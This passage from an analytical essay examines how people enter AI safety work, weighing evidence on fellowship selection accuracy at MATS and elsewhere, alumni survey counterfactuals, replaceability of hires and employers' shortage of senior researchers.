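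Slow hiring was a common complaint. One person went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial, for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious, and some had found that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

Applicants also had trouble showing that they were suitable. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that depended on familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events someone had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the right vocabulary. Someone who has spent 15 years becoming good at a job may have none of this background. Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for. One was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would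 count.

Many interviewees had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Three had received a grant or a paid fellowship to support the career change. Seven eventually could no longer justify continuing. Five had started their own projects or organisations, and three more were considering it.

Employers had reasons to be cautious, and some of the rejections that frustrated applicants may have been correct. One employer had received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

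The change does sometimes work. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, written in March 2025, describes its writer's attempt to move into reducing existential risk late in their career. That June, the writer became operations director of MATS. The job isn't research, but good operations could make many fellows more productive. A count of papers would not measure this effect, or most of what the people in the interview study hoped to do.

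### Moves from safety to capabilities

Some people move from fellowships into industry. Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of the fellowship participants he tracked worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. His data included current fellows, so the share among those who had finished would be somewhat higher. The figure doesn't show whether the fellowships caused these moves. One fellow may have been going to join a lab's engineering team anyway and brought some concern for safety along, while another may have got the job only because of the fellowship.

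The number could rise as programmes broaden. Anthropic's fellowship now has tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Work in either track can help with safety, but it can also make models more capable.

Studies of fellowship alumni also miss lab researchers who move into alignment without changing employer, or who work both on alignment and on making models more capable. Anthropic lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among its team's earlier research, along with GPT-3 and "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as they grow. The same group helped start modern alignment research and build the models that made it urgent.

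Supporters of working at these companies think the access is worth it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* argues that people inside can work more closely with the models and with the staff who make decisions, and that some of these jobs are among the most valuable available. Shah adds that a frontier lab has the computing power for experiments that would be hard to run elsewhere, and that Google's safety policies can influence what governments and other companies do.

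Critics worry that safety researchers help the companies compete. The Future of Life Institute objects to people joining these companies, even on safety teams. One critic argued that Anthropic was adding to a race by hiring many good engineers who, unlike people worried about extinction, wouldn't gladly stop work if the technology became too dangerous. Some also suspect that labs fund safety research to discourage regulation and attract talent. Shah replies that DeepMind's founders cared about safety when it could only harm their reputation, though he accepts that other priorities constantly compete with it.

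Access is a much stronger argument for joining a safety team than for building capabilities in the hope of having influence later. Even a safety researcher could do harm if their work mainly helps a company release a dangerous model sooner. A job title doesn't show how much good or harm a move did, so neither Clay's 4.5% nor the programmes' placement rates measure this.

### Why this route is undercounted

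Fellowships have a reason to track their alumni, because alumni success helps them raise money. Nobody has the same reason to track engineers who went straight from a software company to a lab's safety team. The lab knows their previous jobs but gains little from publishing this information.

Surveys run by the AI safety community don't fill the gap, because AE Studio and Open Philanthropy both found respondents mainly through the community's own forums and contacts. All eleven researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* were at least familiar with EA or the rationalist community. Jones contrasted his count of Anthropic's staff with those interviews, although he thought Anthropic was unusual too.

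Subtracting programme alumni from the size of the field doesn't work either, because the programmes' totals can include industry recruits. A physicist who took a BlueDot course in the evenings, then joined Anthropic, would count as a BlueDot graduate even if the lab had hired them for their physics.

Other routes may also have helped bring in industry recruits. Google DeepMind wants people who already take the risks seriously, and most of them must have read about the risks or discussed them somewhere. For example, an engineer might learn to program at a bank and then decide to work on alignment after reading a book. A survey might record the book's influence but would be unlikely to record the bank's, even though the engineer gained much of the necessary skill there.

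A researcher could avoid some of these gaps by starting from papers instead of programmes, for example by choosing 100 widely used alignment papers and looking up each author's previous jobs. The sample would include people who had never joined a programme or read a forum, though it would still miss lab employees whose research stays internal.

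## Can programmes tell in advance who will be productive?

Programmes can screen out many of the applicants who are unlikely to do well, but they seem much worse at picking the best of those who remain. The most detailed evidence comes from MATS, where applications only modestly predicted how mentors later rated the fellows.

If a programme chooses accurately, its alumni may do well because of who they were when admitted, even if it taught them nothing. If it chooses badly, it turns away many people who would have done just as well as those it admitted. Both can be true of the same programme. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, the programme takes those with the highest scores, and both scores and later productivity follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens as the correlation between scores and productivity rises from 0 (no relation) towards 1 (a perfect relation).

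| Correlation | How many of the best 120 applicants get in | The average fellow is more promising than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 7 | 50% of applicants |
| 0.3 | About 18 | 73% of applicants |
| 0.5 | About 30 | 84% of applicants |
| 0.7 | About 49 | 92% of applicants |

At a correlation of 0.5, the fellows would look impressive compared with the other applicants before the programme began, but about 90 of the best 120 applicants would not be fellows.

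### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

About 2,200 people applied to cohort 10.0, the summer 2026 round. In earlier rounds, mentors had mostly reviewed their own applicants. This time MATS reviewed everyone centrally first, according to the overview on the unsigned MATS selection site. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against set criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted three-quarters of applicants, MATS combined the grades into one composite score:

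composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, half of the technical mark was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. Research skills counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, at 85% if it was in a neighbouring area and at 60% if it was distant. An excellent biologist could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score because their experience was in a distant field.

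Roughly the top 600 MATS applicants reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors could test or interview applicants, and then ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. So about a third of the people mentors were willing to take did not get an immediate offer, and some may have missed out only because their preferred mentor had few places.

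### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

The selection site measures the score's accuracy with a statistic called AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. The AUC was only 0.68 among the 791 of them who applied to mentors in the last stage, a group larger than 600 because MATS also let some people through by other paths. It was 0.71 among all 2,203 applicants, including those who applied to tracks the score was not designed for.

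The 0.82 figure is partly circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the last stage and mentors could rank only those applicants. Together, the two figures imply that a ranked applicant had about a 93% chance of outscoring someone who did not reach the last stage, but only a 68% chance of outscoring an unranked applicant who did.

The 0.68 has the opposite problem, known as restriction of range. Height predicts basketball ability fairly well among adults in general, but much less well among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, MATS had already removed many low scorers before the last stage, so the remaining applicants were more alike and harder to tell apart by score. If mentors had reviewed all 1,683 applicants, the AUC would probably have been between 0.68 and 0.82.

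The next table divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. The counts come from the percentages that the site gives.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the last stage | Ranked by a mentor | Share of last-stage applicants ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
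| Top fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

A high score clearly helped, even in the last stage, but mentors ranked only 29% of the top scorers they saw. Of the 147 people they ranked, 22 (15%) came from the bottom three-fifths of scorers. In all, 260 people from the bottom three-fifths reached the last stage, although the site's commentary claims that such people "essentially never" did.

MATS also gave 393 of the last-stage applicants a test of research taste, in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did for the same people, with an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62. Mentors ranked 47% of those with the best grade and 12% of those with the worst. The test and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they probably measured different things.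 MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that using both raised the AUC to 0.67, but that improvement could be due to chance. Applicants could also cheat on the test. The 24 whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the best group, but mentors ranked only three of them.

Mentors often want different people. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how 25 mentors or mentoring teams ranked their applicants. The correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most of these lists had ten names or fewer, so chance alone would produce a wide spread.

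The results of a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly are better evidence of disagreement. After seeing the results, the companies' mentors turned down 80 of the 87 people who completed the test. According to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 29% of those 80 were on another mentor's list. They may have suited the other mentor's project better, or one of the two judgements may have been wrong. The composite's correlation with test scores was only 0.05, but everyone who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is another case of restricted range.

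### Whether the chosen people did good work

Predicting whom mentors will choose helps programmes run admissions, but mentors may choose badly. A stricter test is whether applications predict what happens during and after the fellowship.

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took a standard coding test from CodeSignal. Their scores predicted admission with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* But among fellows, the scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with mentors' ratings. With 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

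The selection process may explain this apparent paradox. Admitted fellows' scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants, which weakens any correlation. And someone who got in with a poor coding score had probably impressed MATS in another way, perhaps with a strong research record. If that record helped them as much as good coding helped others, coding scores would not predict ratings among fellows even though coding mattered for the work. So the results show that coding scores don't distinguish good fellows from better ones, but the test may still screen out people who would have struggled. MATS still uses a three-to-five-hour coding assessment to choose empirical fellows for winter 2027.

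Using more of the application helps somewhat. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores with education, experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for qualities such as research independence. These features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. The commentary gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which the table contradicts. When the features explain 26% of the variance, the typical prediction error is only about 14% smaller than from guessing the average rating for everyone.

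Even these figures are too high, because the site tested each model on the same fellows it was fitted to. The models covered 67 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 55 in cohort 9.0, and seem to have had nine features each. Nine random features would "explain" about 14% of the variance among 67 fellows and 17% among 55. The standard correction for this reduces 34% to about 23% and 26% to about 12%, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.3.

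Those two rows in the first table are only a rough guide to MATS's accuracy. The correlation among all applicants is probably higher, because these fellows had already been selected. But the correlation with later productivity could be lower, because mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of it.

The figures also come from rounds in which people, rather than a language model, did the central marking. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares human reviewers with a language model that sorted the experience on each applicant's CV by depth. In two cohorts, the reviewers' marks explained 16% and 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings, while the model's counts explained 5% and 6%. The comparison is unfair to the 2026 system, which did much more than count items on a CV. The summer fellows had no ratings yet when the site published its analyses in May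 2026, so nobody could check whether the composite had picked people who did well.

There is weak evidence that central review helped in cohort 9.0, the first cohort to use it in part. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors gave 40% of those fellows an average rating of at least 8 out of 10, compared with 25% in the previous cohort. The commentary reports no clear improvement. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but mentors may have rated more generously that year.

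Applications also seem to predict later papers to some extent. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts for predicting whether a fellow published after the programme. These figures, too, come from testing each model on the fellows used to fit it, and the groups were small, with 21 to 87 people in each. For the group of 21, the AUC of 0.78 has a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.97. A model with several features can separate 21 people fairly well by chance, so these results need checking on new fellows before anyone relies on them.

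In the two most recent MATS cohorts, the best predictor of publishing was a reviewer's mark for the applicant's existing publication record. People who have already published tend to publish again, so it is sensible to select on this mark, but some of the papers MATS counts as alumni output would probably have appeared without MATS.

Programmes that train doctors to do research have similar difficulties. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) found that in American programmes, measures such as grades and admission-test scores did not predict how students did in the programme, how much research they did later or where they chose to work. This held even when comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Restriction of range may explain part of this result too, since only admitted students have a record in the programme.

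### Judging people in person

Meeting a newcomer can reveal things that an application leaves out, but first impressions seem to be noisy too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* includes a small exercise by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher rated each person on a ten-point scale for how promising they had seemed when they met and how promising they seemed at the time of the exercise.

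The average change was 0.05 points, so the researcher had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, so changes of one or two points were common, which is a lot when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed best had originally struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those who made the best first impression mostly stayed promising or slipped a little, while those who made a poor one varied much more and tended to improve.

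The researcher did not take the numbers too seriously, because the early ratings were guesses, made years later, at what the first impressions had been. Knowing how people turned out may have made the remembered impressions closer to the later ratings, in which case the real first impressions were even less accurate. The later ratings are also one person's opinion, based partly on online searches for what people had done since.

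Lawrence Chan, who wrote the post, received several discouraging signals besides his two rejections from OpenAI. At a CFAR workshop in 2015, an organiser told him he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. Beth Barnes had a research internship go so badly that she decided she was unsuited to technical work. Later, an AI lab didn't extend her fixed-term job and instead offered her a very junior operations role. She went on to run the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center that became METR. Scott Emmons failed to get an internship at CHAI, and then did his doctorate there.

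These stories show that a rejection can be a poor guide to someone's future, but they don't show how often this happens. Chan collected them from people who had succeeded, and people whom labs had rightly rejected would have had no reason to contribute. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* also points out that people improve. An organiser who doubted Chan's mathematics in 2015 could have judged his ability correctly at the time without foreseeing what he would learn.

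A longer trial should help. Neel Nanda, who selects his own MATS fellows, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem. He invites around 32 of them to a five-week online programme that ends with a two-week project in pairs, then accepts about eight into the full fellowship. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says this lets him find the best applicants and not just those with good credentials, but he calls his assessment of their potential "still super noisy". In one round, five of his eight fellows had hardly any experience of interpretability. He reports that all his recent fellows have published a paper at a top conference as joint first author. Because he also supervised the papers, this impressive record reflects his teaching and ideas as well as his selection.

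Nanda's trainees also show how much the results of a trial and a written application can differ. In summer 2026, 23 of them went through MATS's regular process, and 14 did not pass the central review. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14 (57%), compared with five of the nine who passed (56%), according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* Nanda may have done much of the ranking himself, so this doesn't prove that the composite was inaccurate for them. But he seems to have learned very little from a failed central review about people whose research he had already seen.

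Even long trials leave doubt about who will be productive. Barnes, who has since hired people herself, says that how fast someone will improve matters most and is harder to judge than current skill. She also found that people's performance in work trials depended heavily on how much attention she gave them and whether they worked from the office.

### Do the best people stand out?

An organiser who works with ML4Good trusts applications more. After rating hundreds of candidates, the organiser doesn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth during or after a bootcamp. In the organiser's view, the people who will achieve most are usually among the strong applicants, so uncertainty about which borderline applicants to admit matters little.

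That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a bootcamp of 20 people, the top and bottom tenths are two people each. If the ratings were worthless, there would still be about an 80% chance that neither of the two lowest-rated people finished in the top two. ML4Good gets 130 to 150 applications for each bootcamp, so someone who has rated hundreds of candidates may have seen only a few bootcamps. Worthless ratings would get through four bootcamps in a row without such a miss about 42% of the time. They would get through twenty only about 1% of the time, so a run that long would be good evidence that the ratings work.

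The organiser also claims only a limited ability to predict who will do best. ML4Good takes 15 or more people partly because it doesn't know exactly who the top three will be. This fits the MATS data reasonably well, since both suggest that ratings are better at identifying people who probably won't excel than at ranking the strong ones. The anonymous researcher's list fits less well, because one of the two best people had seemed below average. But that researcher was comparing impressions from a single meeting with how people had done years later. Someone can stand out at an eight-day bootcamp without becoming an exceptional researcher, and the reverse must also happen.

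Returning applicants provide some evidence of how often a programme's later decision differs from its first. Of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS, 567 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 86 of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known (46%) had applied before. Among empirical applicants in the last stage, returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4), but mentors ranked 26% of the returning applicants and 15% of the first-timers.

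Some of these people had probably been good enough the first time. Others will have improved, learned how to write a better application or got to know a mentor. Those with the least hope of getting in may not have tried again. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out everyone who stopped trying. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a Redwood programme rejected them.

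## Would these people have entered, and the jobs been filled, anyway?

Many alumni would probably have entered the field without the programme they attended, but how many is unknown. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison of its alumni with similar people who didn't attend, so most of the evidence comes from asking alumni what they think they would have done otherwise. Even less is known about whether someone equally good would have filled their jobs if they hadn't. Employers report plenty of promising juniors and a shortage of people who can supervise them, which suggests that many junior researchers are fairly easy to replace.

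### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters specialises in evaluation, was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find and extract each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live web page. Her list includes MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship, as well as some that train people for policy work, such as Talos and Horizon.

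| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Chosen its outcome measures before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats about its methods beside the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on participants' own answers. Thomas-Walters estimated that total spending on such programmes was at least $70 million. She stressed that most are small and run by busy people with no training in evaluation.

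The audit covers only what programmes publish, so a zero in the table doesn't rule out unpublished evidence. She also thought the best-funded programmes shared the fewest details. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to commission one. He added that MATS has more money than any of the others and publishes a lot of data. Only one of the 17 programmes had published a full outside assessment, so the exchange doesn't settle whether better-funded programmes share less.

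The audit prompted ML4Good to publish the impact assessment it had written for a funding application. ML4Good was not among the 17, so this doesn't change the counts in the table. MATS says it is working on a new impact analysis.

### What alumni say would have happened

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. On the same question, 10% said MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

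The 78% is hard to interpret because *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* doesn't report how many people chose "possibly" and how many chose "probably". If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means a 75% chance, then MATS was necessary for somewhere between about 20% of the publications (if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly") and about 59% (if they all chose "probably").

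A fellow who would otherwise have written a different paper could also truthfully say that this one would not exist. The answers are therefore better evidence about which papers appeared than about how much research the alumni did in total.

Some answers are hard to interpret. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, said that these would probably not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers may refer to different conferences, or the respondent may have ticked every answer that sounded favourable.

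Thirty percent of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding in the survey, because people that motivated are the most likely to have found another way into alignment research. She may be right, but people had other reasons for their answers. When MATS asked some alumni in an earlier survey why they would have accepted such a low stipend, they mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the free housing, office and food. Someone with no other way into the field might also have been willing to come unpaid.

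Fellows' own alternative plans are more informative. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing if it did not exist:

| Alternative that winter | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Work at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
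| Taking classes | 13% |

Fellows were asked to pick one answer, although according to MATS's summary they could give several. If each gave only one, 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor. They answered before experiencing the programme, so gratitude for it can't have influenced their answers.

The previous summer's fellows could choose more than one alternative. According to MATS, half said they might have done independent research, 46% that they might have studied on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company. Many must have been considering more than one.

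Both sets of answers cover a single season. Someone who would have spent that winter at a technology company might still have moved into alignment a year later, and someone who would have done research alone might have run out of money or given up. The answers do suggest that for a large minority, MATS replaced unsupervised alignment research with supervised research, which is a benefit but a smaller one than bringing someone into the field.

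One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. An evaluator would be right to count that person as an additional researcher, but might be wrong to assume that the change was an improvement.

It is easier to establish when someone received a job offer than when they changed their plans, and the date of an offer can sometimes rule out a course as its cause. Most of the participants in ARENA's spring 2025 course who had job offers already held them when it began, and came mainly to learn skills that would help them do those jobs better. The course can't have caused these offers, although it may have made the people more productive.

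### Founders' statements

The strongest claims come from alumni who started organisations. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland was more cautious about Timaeus. He thought something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS, and the founder of PRISM Eval said this was "possibly" true of PRISM Eval.

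Founders know a lot about how their organisations began, such as when they met their co-founders and whether they had other plans. Hobbhahn's claim is more believable because he has described how MATS let him see potential colleagues at work before he committed to anything.

Even if Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, MATS may not deserve all the credit for it. Hobbhahn has also credited personal grants and Apollo's funders, which may have been just as necessary. And without Apollo, many of its researchers would presumably be working on AI safety somewhere else. The effect of MATS is therefore the difference between what they do at Apollo and what they would have done instead, which could be much smaller than Apollo's total output.

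### Why these answers may be wrong

People can't observe what they would have done without a programme, and they report its effect on them to an organisation that gave them money, friends and perhaps a reference. A former head of BlueDot's AI safety courses wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so the organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

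The MATS selection site's commentary on the 2025 alumni survey recommends treating the answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact. That is sensible for the survey as a whole, given who tends to reply, but an individual can also underestimate a programme's effect. A researcher may believe they got a job through talent when a phone call from their MATS mentor persuaded the employer.

Research on elite colleges shows that the success of alumni can be misleading evidence of a college's effect. *Elite Schools and Opting In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) matched students by the colleges they had applied to, a method two economists had used in 2002. People who apply to similar colleges probably have similar abilities and ambitions, wherever they end up studying. Among men, the apparent benefit of attending a more selective college disappeared after this matching.

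Fellowships could still have an effect, because someone who misses out on one elite college usually attends another good one, while a rejected fellowship applicant may get no research training at all. But the men who attended the most selective colleges could sincerely have credited those colleges with their success, and a survey of them would then have shown a large effect where the matched comparison found none.

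### When someone else would have taken the job

Even if a programme brings someone into the field and they get a job at a safety organisation, the hire produces no extra research if the organisation would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters found no evidence on this from any of the 17 programmes. The closest was a statement by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 placements, it had introduced an employer to someone the employer was not otherwise considering. This doesn't show that the candidates were better than the people the employers would otherwise have hired.

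The following example is illustrative, and its percentages are assumptions. A programme has 100 alumni, of whom 80 enter the field. A quarter of those 80, or 20 people, entered only because of the programme. Half of the 20 took a job that someone equally good would have filled. That leaves 10 added researchers:

added researchers = alumni × share who enter × share who entered because of the programme × share who were not replaceable

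100 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 10

The programme could truthfully advertise that 80% of its alumni work in the field. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, then all three together.

| Assumption changed | Enter the field | Enter because of the programme | Added researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Only 40% of alumni enter | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% of entrants needed the programme | 80 | 8 | 4 |
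| 50% of entrants needed the programme | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% were replaceable | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 10% were replaceable | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| All three unfavourable (40%, 10%, 90%) | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All three favourable (90%, 50%, 10%) | 90 | 45 | About 40 |

The unfavourable and favourable cases differ by a factor of about 100. The share of people who enter accounts for little of this difference, because it varies only from 40% to 90%. Programmes focus on reporting that share, but the other two quantities matter much more and have hardly been measured.

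BlueDot's review of its 2022 applicants implies that between 10% and 19% of those who moved into AI safety did so because of the course. For MATS, the share may have been as high as 63% in winter 2023–24, if everyone who did not expect to be doing alignment research that winter would have stayed out of the field for good without the programme. That is very unlikely, so a quarter seems a reasonable but very rough guess.

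Stipends and computing at MATS cost up to $39,000 per fellow, so 100 fellows would cost up to $3.9 million before housing and staff. If the starting assumptions are right, that is up to $390,000 for each added researcher. If the chance that each was replaceable is 90%, it rises to nearly $2 million for each added researcher.

Replaceability also depends on what happens to the person who loses out. Suppose an alumnus gets a post at METR and the runner-up takes one at Redwood instead, displacing a third person. The chain ends when someone leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. Training one more qualified person, however good, adds no working researchers if 300 qualified people already compete for 100 posts, but adds one if there are only 80.

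A new hire can still help by being better than the runner-up. Ten hires who are each 10% more productive than the people they displaced add as much as one extra researcher. The gain could be much larger if a programme finds one of the few people who account for most of a field's progress.

But Thomas-Walters argues that those exceptional people, though hard to replace, are also the most likely to have found a job without help. Less obvious candidates may need a programme more but be easier to replace. Suppose that 10% of one programme's entrants needed it and 90% were irreplaceable in their jobs, while at another programme 50% needed it and 20% were irreplaceable. With 80 entrants each, the first would add about seven researchers and the second eight. A programme has to estimate both percentages to know which kind of applicant to favour.

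### What employers are short of

In late 2025, MATS asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field what limited their growth. A major obstacle for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. Internal headcount limits stopped some large organisations from hiring more people, even though they had room for them.

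If supervision is the bottleneck, an extra junior mostly competes with other juniors for the same supervisor. Fellowships also take up supervisors' time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS's mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own research. But mentoring can also teach people to lead research, and Kidd says that several mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit MATS with helping them do so. A fellowship that produced one new supervisor might create room for several juniors.

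Other sources also suggest that juniors are not the main shortage. Conor Barnes (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that respondents had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Junior technical researchers were not on the list. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented newcomer enough background for a job, though not for one in technical research.

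BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports demand for people who can lead work independently and already have a strong record, inside or outside the field. That favours experienced engineers and scientists over people whose first research project was a three-month fellowship.

Meanwhile, the number of trained juniors is growing quickly. Weronika Żurek, who in spring 2026 reviewed about three years of posts on hiring needs, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. That is 12 to 16 graduates for each of the roughly 160 technical jobs that McAleese's growth rate would add by the end of the year, though his count is probably too low and departures also create openings.

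Kidd's own figures also support this. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he says that applications to be a MATS fellow are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working safety researchers is growing 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, there would be about three times as many applications per researcher. He concludes that the field needs more founders and training programmes to make use of these applicants.

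These sources aren't independent. Żurek had been in the field for four months and warns that much of her information came from Kidd and MATS. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all want to persuade people to take courses or apply for jobs, though they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior people. What employers say they want may also differ from whom they hire.

The evidence on individual vacancies is contradictory. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which focuses mostly on jobs outside research, reports the 2026 interviews with senior career-changers and employers. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in each round who seemed qualified to go further, which suggests that a good replacement was usually available. But interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months because organisations preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. Someone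 hired into a post that would otherwise have stayed empty is a clear addition.

Both can be true if many applicants look good on paper but few can do the job without close supervision. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker gave a similar explanation for why organisations compete for a small pool of people while talented newcomers struggle to get in: the newcomers lack training, contacts and knowledge of the field. If a fellowship provides these, it can enable someone whom no organisation would have hired to fill an empty post. Assuming that half of alumni are replaceable would then be too pessimistic.

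### How AI changes the demand for juniors

Employers told MATS that AI was already raising the standard expected of newcomers. They found that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they could recognise and correct bad designs. Juniors often accepted whatever the tool produced, and colleagues then had to rewrite the code. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on.

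At the time of the interviews, technical organisations still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda. Many fellows do similar work, usually on a problem that a mentor has proposed or shaped. But most technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. A fellowship could therefore place its fellows well now while training them for work that AI will soon do. MATS itself suggests that producing people who set research agendas may be worth more than producing more people to work on existing ones.

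These predictions could be wrong. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its previous report on hiring needs, from 2024, had held up, though the types of researcher in that report still seemed useful.

### Would a few months' head start be worth it?

MATS has a good answer to the objection that its fellows would have entered the field anyway. Kidd says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to place people who would otherwise never be hired, so it selects the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, colleagues and computing power. He expects very advanced AI within a few years, so research done a year earlier could be much more useful. He also argues that people with better options would take them. MATS pays less than many industry jobs and has less prestige than a permanent post at a good safety organisation.

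This shows that fellows think MATS is their best option, but not how much better it is than the next best. Kidd describes the alternative as applying for a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor replies to an email. That might delay some people by a year and others by a month.

The illustrative programme shows when helping people start sooner is worth more than adding researchers. Sixty of its 80 entrants would have entered anyway. If each of them starts six months sooner, but half take jobs that someone equally good would have filled in the meantime, the earlier starts add 15 years of research in total, whereas the 10 added researchers provide 10 years of research every year. The earlier starts are therefore worth more only if the research will matter for less than 18 months. If each person starts a year sooner instead, that limit rises to three years.

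So Kidd's reply is strongest if advanced AI is very close and the programme saves people a lot of time. There is little published evidence on how much time it saves. At most 24% of respondents in 2024 said that MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more, and publishing sooner doesn't necessarily mean starting a career sooner. Many of the others thought their paper might not have happened at all without MATS, so the true average time saved could be much larger than this suggests.

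### Screening and new organisations

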